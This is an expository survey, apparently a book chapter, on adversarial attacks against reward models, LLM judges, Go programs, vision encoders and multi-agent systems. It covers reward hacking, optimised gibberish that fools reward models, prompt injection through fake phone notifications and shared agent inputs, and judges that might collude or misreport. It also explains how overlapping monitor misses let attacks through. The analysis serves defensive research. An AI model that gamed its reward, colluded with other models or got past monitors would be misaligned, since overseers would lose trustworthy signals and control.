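| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.07 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
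| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.25, near n = 12, and returns to zero at d = α/β = 2.5, near n = 1,400. Picking the best-scoring of 1,400 answers would do no better on average than taking the first one, and sampling more than that would do worse.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

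The gold model is only a stand-in for human raters, so these curves don't capture any mismatch between what raters prefer and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How far should the policy drift?

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealised case. True values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that

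gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. On average, about 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The largest of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which explains the logarithm.

Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 3.9, and drift beyond a KL of 7.6 does not raise that limit. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 4.5 and the useful drift to 9.9, so robustness improves very slowly with more data.

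Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could achieve followed √(ln M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well, so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow.

### Attacks on current reward models

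Ordinary training for high scores finds a reward model's errors incidentally, but an attacker can search for them directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores above a threshold and a second reward model scores as low as possible. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer higher than an ordinary one but the human judges preferred the ordinary one.

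| Target | Dedicated attacker (%) | Ordinary training, run too long (%) | Synonym swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 24 | 13 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 18 | 18 |

All three targets were among the leaders on a public benchmark, and each had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation.

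Bukharin and colleagues trained the policies in the middle column for three times the duration that gave the best results. In a related test with a simulated gold model, the resulting answers often remained good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Ordinary training found the scoring model's serious errors much less often than an attacker built to look for them did.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, went further from normal language. Their attacker writes ordinary text, and a fixed scrambling table then replaces each token with another before the reward model sees it. Reinforcement learning, using only the scores, teaches the attacker which text scores well after scrambling. Against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, average scores were:

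- −3.4 for random tokens
- 17.5 for reference answers from GPT-5
- 43.8 for the optimised gibberish, with all 800 samples beating the reference answer to the same prompt

Before training, the scrambled text scored −18.2 on average, so the reward model did not give high scores to gibberish in general. As with the 2013 images, random changes had little effect, but a search found effective ones.

Zhang and colleagues put no limit on drift from the starting policy, and a limit would matter a great deal. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish string a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence from the starting policy above 14,000, compared with 10 for choosing the best of 60,000 samples. The attack proves that high-scoring gibberish exists, but not that ordinary RLHF would ever produce it.

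### When the judge is a language model

A developer can ask a general language model to grade answers instead of training a reward model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 12 such judges with 15 attacks and 7 defences, which found the judges broadly vulnerable. Changing only the judge's prompt template could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted the usual attacks, but combining optimised text with a long irrelevant ending raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

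*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks through a judge's system prompt (its standing instructions) worked considerably better than attacks through the text under review. A policy being trained with RLHF normally controls only its own answers, so the weaker attacks are the relevant ones.

An optimiser can also beat a judge by generating many candidates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that some of them will be false positives.

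AI judges can also miss attacks on other models. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model in the table above, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for the AI judges, which had to prefer the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation to confirm an attack. But a developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought the reward model much safer than it was.

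### Can training make a reward model robust?

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The main benefit was that policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The best quality reached in the simulated setting rose only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

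That test used the same kind of attacker as training did. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, checked whether robustness carries over to other attacks. They edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, trying 256 variants at each, until it outscored the preferred one. In another test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted the attack as successful if the answer's score rose. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

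| Reward model trained on | Typos and word shuffles | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD on word embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| A combination | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on a combination of attacks did best overall and barely changed ordinary accuracy, which fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. But an attack outside the training mix, using swaps that a language model proposed as plausible in context, still succeeded 97% of the time. It took 83 steps on average, up from 49. The test counts every reversal as a failure, even if the swaps turned a bad answer into a good one, so some of these successes may not be errors.

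The robust reward models modestly improved RLHF. A policy trained with the combined model drifted less, and a judge model chose its answers in about 46% of comparisons, against 40% to 43% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, with the rest tied.

Other repairs don't change how the reward model is trained. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer to remove the directions that respond to known tricks, and improves results on 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers. Those pairs are fixed, so they don't test attacks adapted to the edited model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) borrows the idea of a certified radius. For each answer, it computes the smallest change to the reward model's weights that would flip whether training encourages or discourages that answer, and it gives less influence to answers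 where that change is small. This reduced reward hacking on two benchmarks, but the radius only covers errors in the weights and guarantees nothing about unusual text.

Two further proposals use the min-max form of adversarial training. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the policy as the adversary. It alternates between fitting the reward model to all human data so far and training a policy to find the reward model's biggest exploit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead treats the reward as the adversary and trains the policy for the worst reward function that a stated correlation allows. Someone still has to choose that correlation, which limits the adversary as ε does in norm-bounded attacks.

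### Alignment methods that lean on a helper

The proxy argument extends to every method that uses one AI system, a helper, to train or check another. Any exploitable errors in the helper become weaknesses in the method. Attacks on superhuman Go programs show that even a highly skilled system can have such errors. Their effect depends on how strongly the main system's training optimises against the helper.

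The pressure on the helper is greatest when it supplies the training signal, as a reward model does. It is as great in most schemes for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Imitation learning involves much less pressure, because the model copies recorded human answers and has no score to exploit, but the model also tends to stop improving at about the level of the people it copies.

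A helper that only inspects the finished system still faces some optimisation pressure, even though nothing trains the system to fool it. A laboratory that has spent a fortune on a model will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again. If the check misses 5% of bad models and each new version is an independent draw, at least one of ten bad versions will pass about 40% of the time.

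One remedy is to make the helper models more robust. Another is to design methods that tolerate weak helpers, for example by preventing the main system from querying the models that inspect it, or by using several inspectors that work in different ways. Using varied inspectors only partly solves the problem, because adversarial examples often transfer between models and an attacker can combine several in one input.

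### Would fresh human feedback be enough?

Defenders of RLHF reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy is likely to write, not about every possible text. If people keep rating those answers and the developers keep retraining the reward model, each exploit shows up in the ratings and soon stops getting a high score. On this view, poor robustness means that RLHF needs more human ratings, and so far larger models have needed fewer.

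Gao and colleagues' formula gives this reply some support. If k rounds of fresh feedback divide a total distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, the final gain increases by

β · d · ln k.

With β = 0.4 and d = 5, four rounds add about 2.8. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the formula must fail for very short rounds. The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove does not settle the matter, because it assumes the developers choose all comparisons in advance.

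Correcting the reward model could still require an impractical amount of data. A moderate number of corrections will be enough if each removes a whole class of exploits. But if raters have to see nearly every exploit separately, the reward model saves little labour, and the developers might as well have people score the policy directly. Experience with classifiers supports this more pessimistic view, since adversarial training recomputes its attacks at every step and still leaves many errors. Tamber and colleagues' result on plausible word swaps supports it too. However, Bukharin and colleagues needed only two rounds, which suggests that a moderate number of corrections can be enough, though only for one kind of attacker.

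Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how much harm a failure would do. Optimists expect exploits of a reward model to appear early, look silly and make the product worse, which gives companies a strong reason to fix them. Pessimists worry about the stage at which models must learn to do things that people cannot demonstrate. That may take far more training than people can supervise, and a policy rewarded for bad behaviour even briefly might learn to hide it when corrected. One proposed safeguard is to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever raters find an exploit, correct the reward model, and train again from there. The final policy would then never have received a reward for the exploits that raters caught. All of this assumes that raters can recognise a bad answer, an ability that improving the reward model cannot give them.

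### Would a limit on drift be enough?

Most RLHF includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a starting model that writes sensible text. This penalty probably explains much of the difference between the gibberish that an unconstrained attacker finds and the mild quirks of ordinary over-trained policies.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty works by stopping optimisation early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A drift limit therefore protects by giving up some of the possible gain, and the developer has to know where the gold score peaks to set it. The loss is tolerable if the starting model can already do the task and training only has to bring the ability out, but it is much larger if the policy has to move a long way to learn something new. Because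 KL is an average, the limit also gives weak protection against a harmful answer that appears once in a hundred conversations.

### Would it help to drop the reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to attack. Some defenders of RLHF expected this to eliminate the robustness problem.

Training policies directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, did not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of policies trained with DPO and related methods. The win rates fitted the same curve, d(α − β ln d), that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length, a common source of false reward, did not remove the effect and may have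 made it worse. A limited set of comparisons leaves most answers unrated, so the policy still has to extrapolate to them, using a proxy that is now implicit in the policy itself.

### The collusion objection

Woodside and Hendrycks list another objection, without endorsing it: once two intelligent agents can reason about each other, they "will necessarily collude", whatever their goals. Even a proxy that could not be fooled would then offer no protection, because it would knowingly give the other agent a high score.

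"Necessarily" is too strong, because collusion needs two systems that can coordinate and that each gain from it. A present-day reward model reads a text and returns a number, and it has no evident stake in the outcome. The objection is stronger for capable language models acting as judges, especially if the judge and the policy are copies of one model. The proxy argument also has a gap here. Adversarial training tests whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, but a judge could pass every such test and still misreport what it found. Research on honesty and transparency addresses that problem more directly, and Woodside and Hendrycks suggest that both would undercut collusion.

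### How far do norm-ball results bear on this?

Woodside and Hendrycks defend research on images because gradient attacks on vision systems are already very strong, and so may show early what stronger optimisers will do to text. They also acknowledge that little knowledge seemed to pass between the two fields at the time.

Since then, mostly methods have carried over from image research. Optimised inputs expose errors that random ones miss, a fixed test overstates robustness, and training against one attack protects unevenly against others. Work on reward models now directly supports all three findings, so concern about learned proxies no longer depends on an analogy with images.

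The techniques themselves have transferred less well. PGD on word embeddings, the method most similar to norm-ball training in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, lowered the success rate of gradient-guided swaps only from 95.3% to 92.7%. Certificates are even less useful, because the outputs of a policy being optimised do not stay within a small distance of any particular text.

A robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 also has no counterpart in RLHF, because it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to encounter an error. The dispute over RLHF depends on how often a policy finds outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, and on whether people correct these errors faster than training finds new ones. Gao and colleagues found that a policy five times larger did not overoptimise the reward model more, which is mildly reassuring on the first point, but both of their policies were tiny by current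 standards. Norm-ball tests measure neither rate, because they attack a finished model that nobody is correcting.

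## What happens when one AI system supplies another's inputs?

During training, a reward model gives another system a score to learn from. AI systems also supply each other's inputs after training. In a game, a program's moves create the position that its opponent must judge. In a pipeline, one component's output becomes the next one's input, as when an image encoder turns a picture into numbers for a language model. An agent may read messages, web pages or images that other agents or outsiders have produced. Whoever controls the supplier can search for outputs that make the receiver fail. A game limits this attacker to legal moves, and a norm budget may limit how much the attacker can change a pipeline's inputs, but an attacker targeting an agent that reads the open web may face no limit.

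### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

The best evidence about opponents comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The main experiments, from 2022 to 2024, targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

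In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Each adversary began with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions, then stronger ones, and then ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

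One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting much stronger than the best human players. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

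Both adversaries lose to amateurs, and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they "are still pretty weak". Yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. A program that had simply become better at Go would not lose to amateurs, so the adversaries must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo. KataGo's own estimates also suggest this. For most of a lost game, it puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

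People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. Strong play alone achieves much less. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), but Shin was the one with a head start, of two stones. (The comparison is rough, since the versions of KataGo and the time limits differed.)

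### How the Go defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

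In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed against each. They consider KataGo superhuman at 64 visits or more.

| Defended program | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 512 | 91 |
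| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from both attacks above | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo, retrained by the researchers | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo, retrained by the researchers | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| New program with a vision transformer | Different architecture | 65,536 | 78 |

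The adversary in the top row steers KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from recapturing. It does not use a ring. More search helped against both attacks on the December 2023 network. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds most closely resemble adversarial training for images. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as that version, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits,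 so the training had made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, though training it took 26% of the computation used for the defended version.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the vulnerability came from convolutional networks, which may evaluate a group of stones using a local rule that fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to about the level of the best human players. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutions are therefore at most part of the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

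These experiments are somewhat encouraging for defenders. Stopping a known attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But each repair protected against only a narrow range of attacks. Rings look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but training KataGo on some rings did not protect it against others. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too.

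Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the newest networks. The KataGo project switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026 and has announced no adversarial tests of them. The 2024 result suggests that switching to a transformer will not by itself remove the weakness. However, the research transformer was not trained against ring attacks, whereas KataGo's main run had already included some of that training.

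Adversarial attacks also work in cooperative games. In Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen and a score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a fixed agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversarial partner. A partner can always ruin the score by refusing to help, which would reveal nothing about the agent, so the method searches only for partners that behave rationally. In another game, agents trained against such partners scored well against two attacks of this kind.

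### When guarantees carry through a pipeline

A Go adversary can lead its opponent into almost any position. If the change that enters a pipeline is small, however, it is sometimes possible to prove that the whole pipeline is safe. Suppose that a component f processes the input x and passes f(x) to a component g. Suppose also that f has a Lipschitz constant of L and that a certificate for g covers every change up to r around f(x). An input change of size ε reaches g with a size of at most Lε, so the certificate still applies if

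L · ε ≤ r.

If the first system has a Lipschitz constant of L = 3, an input change of size ε = 0.1 can change its output by up to 0.3. This exceeds the second system's certified radius of 0.25, so the certificate no longer applies. It guarantees the pipeline's answer only for input changes up to 0.25/3, or about 0.083.

When components form a chain, their Lipschitz constants multiply, as those of a network's layers do. The same happens in a loop. If two components pass their outputs back and forth and each full round stretches a change by a factor of 1.2, ten rounds can stretch it by a factor of about 6.2. Components with a constant of 1 or less avoid this growth, which is a reason to use Lipschitz networks early in a pipeline.

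The norms have to match as well. If an attack can move each of an encoder's 768 output values by 0.01, the L2 length of the change can reach about 0.28, so an L2 certificate with a radius of 0.25 does not cover every such change. The certificate for g also has to hold at the value g receives. If f and g each have a certificate on 80% of the inputs that enter the pipeline, both may have one on as few as 60%.

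A pipeline can resist attacks even when the formula no longer guarantees its answer. Suppose the first component triples x₁ and divides x₂ by 5, and the second component uses only the x₂ result. The first component's Lipschitz constant is 3, so the formula again guarantees the answer only for input changes up to about 0.083. But because the second component doesn't use the tripled value, the pipeline withstands input changes of at least 1.25, fifteen times as large. A verifier that treats the pipeline as one large network can detect this extra robustness, though it has a larger network to check.

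Guarantees compose perfectly when a certificate shows that the first component's output does not change. If a sign reader returns "stop" for every picture in the perturbation ball, the planner that uses its output receives the same word for all of them. Without that certificate, a tiny change in the picture can switch the label from "stop" to "yield", and no finite Lipschitz constant L can describe the switch. Generated text has the same problem because, when two possible next words are almost tied, a slight change in the input can swap them and may alter everything the model writes afterwards. Bounds based on L therefore work for components that exchange numbers but offer little for agents that exchange prose.

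### One image encoder in many models

Many developers build vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by connecting an existing image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. An attacker who can make the encoder misrepresent a picture does not need access to the rest of the system. In the extreme case, the altered picture gets exactly the same encoding as another picture, and no language model that relies on the encoder can tell the two apart, however robust it is. The same is true of every other product that uses that encoder.

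Several studies have attacked the image encoders that supply a language model's inputs. *VEAttack* (2025) perturbs images against the encoder alone, regardless of the downstream task. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also misleads whole vision-language models through the encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients through the much larger language model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes perturbations that transfer between CLIP encoders and to the vision-language models built on them.

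*VEAttack*'s perturbations mostly failed against other models when they came from the larger, specialised encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. *VEAttack* attributes this to each encoder representing pictures in its own way, so that a change that matters to one is irrelevant to another. A buyer who wants the protection of different encoders has to check which one each product contains, because products from different companies may share one.

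Sharing also means that a single repair could protect many models, but its side effects would reach those models too. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP encoders with ones hardened against adversarial perturbations and found that the hardened encoders did worse in most cases under natural variation in the pictures.

### Altered images and hidden instructions among agents

An agent that can see a screen or open a web page takes in material from people it has no reason to trust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025) tested agents that operate Android phones. The attackers disguised misleading content as phone notifications, and their highest success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, was 93%. Training an agent's image encoder against norm-bounded perturbations would not stop this attack, because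 a notification can mislead the agent without any pixel-level perturbation.

The attacker does not need the agent's weights either. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows roughly what the agent does but can only use it as a customer would. The attack alters pictures and text together so that both push the agent towards the same goal.

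An attacker can compromise a team of agents by getting malicious input to just one of them. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) studies attacks that enter through an agent that takes outside input and spread to the others through the agents' messages. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) sorts attacks by where they enter. An attacker may alter incoming images and text, impersonate an agent, plant false records in an agent's memory, or insert the same misleading text into several agents' standing instructions. Shared misleading text is a particular problem for systems that rely on agreement, because it gives the agents the same bias, and agreement that results from this bias provides no more evidence than one agent's answer.

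Some altered images spread from agent to agent. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) simulates 128 agents that chat with each other and each keep an album of ten images. Four agents are compromised at the start. One type of attack changes the whole image within an L-infinity budget, and another changes only the border. In the main experiments, every agent runs the same vision-language model, which makes the attack spread more easily, according to the paper.

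If each agent compromised by such an image passed it on to one new agent per round, four compromised agents would become 128 after five rounds. Real growth would be slower, since many conversations would be with agents that already had the image. The image would also disappear from an agent's album as newer ones replaced it. Suppose an agent shows the image to ten others before that happens. If 20% of them are compromised, each case leads to two more and the attack grows. If a defence lowers the rate to 8%, each case leads to only 0.8 more on average, and the attack dies out. A defence too weak to protect a single agent might therefore still stop an outbreak. But an attacker could restart the outbreak by improving the image enough to raise the rate above 10%, so testing a defence against a fixed image is as inconclusive here as it is for a classifier.

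### What can make these attacks costlier

A real system is rarely a single frozen model that an attacker can query without limit. Its designers can restrict access, use different models for different jobs, check what passes between them and ask a person to approve important steps. The evidence for these measures varies, and most of it concerns the effort and resources an attack requires.

Limiting attackers' access to a program has fairly good support as a defense. Wang and colleagues' adversary depended on being able to run KataGo's network without limit. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained on. But secrecy protects less once people understand a weakness. Players have since used ring attacks by hand to beat FineArt, whose code is closed, and the expert on the team needed only game records to learn the method.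 Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, so that the program keeps changing, but they did not test this.

The same low win rates and the failed transfers between specialised encoders support using varied components. Suppose an attack fools each of three models 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, it fools a majority 10.4% of the time, but if the models share an encoder and always fail together, the figure stays at 20%. Real systems probably fall in between. The Go transformer had learned the same weakness from similar training, so a new architecture may add less variety than expected. In a team of agents, mixing models should slow the spread of an altered image, although an unaffected agent could still pass it on.

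Checks between stages work well against the attack they were built for. The rule against early passing stopped one Go adversary completely, but the next adversary won without exploiting early passes. Search is a more general check because it tests the network's suggested move before KataGo plays it, and more search lowered the adversaries' win rates in nearly every comparison. For agents, the paper on phone notifications recommends verifying that on-screen elements are genuine, and *Don't Trust Your Upstream* proposes a guard called T-Guard for teams. Such guards need testing against adaptive attacks, because thorough searches for attacks got past all twelve defences in the October 2025 study of language models. Models that monitor other models can also be fooled. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if the misses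 overlap, up to 10% of attacks could pass all three checks, and an attacker will search for those.

The evidence for human review is indirect. Amateurs easily beat the Go adversaries, and a person watching the board could have seen the ring forming long before KataGo's estimate fell. This suggests that people are useful reviewers when a machine's mistake looks strange to them. They are much less useful when a perturbation is too small to see, because they would have to judge the agent's proposed action, such as an unexpected payment, without any visible sign that the image behind it had been altered.
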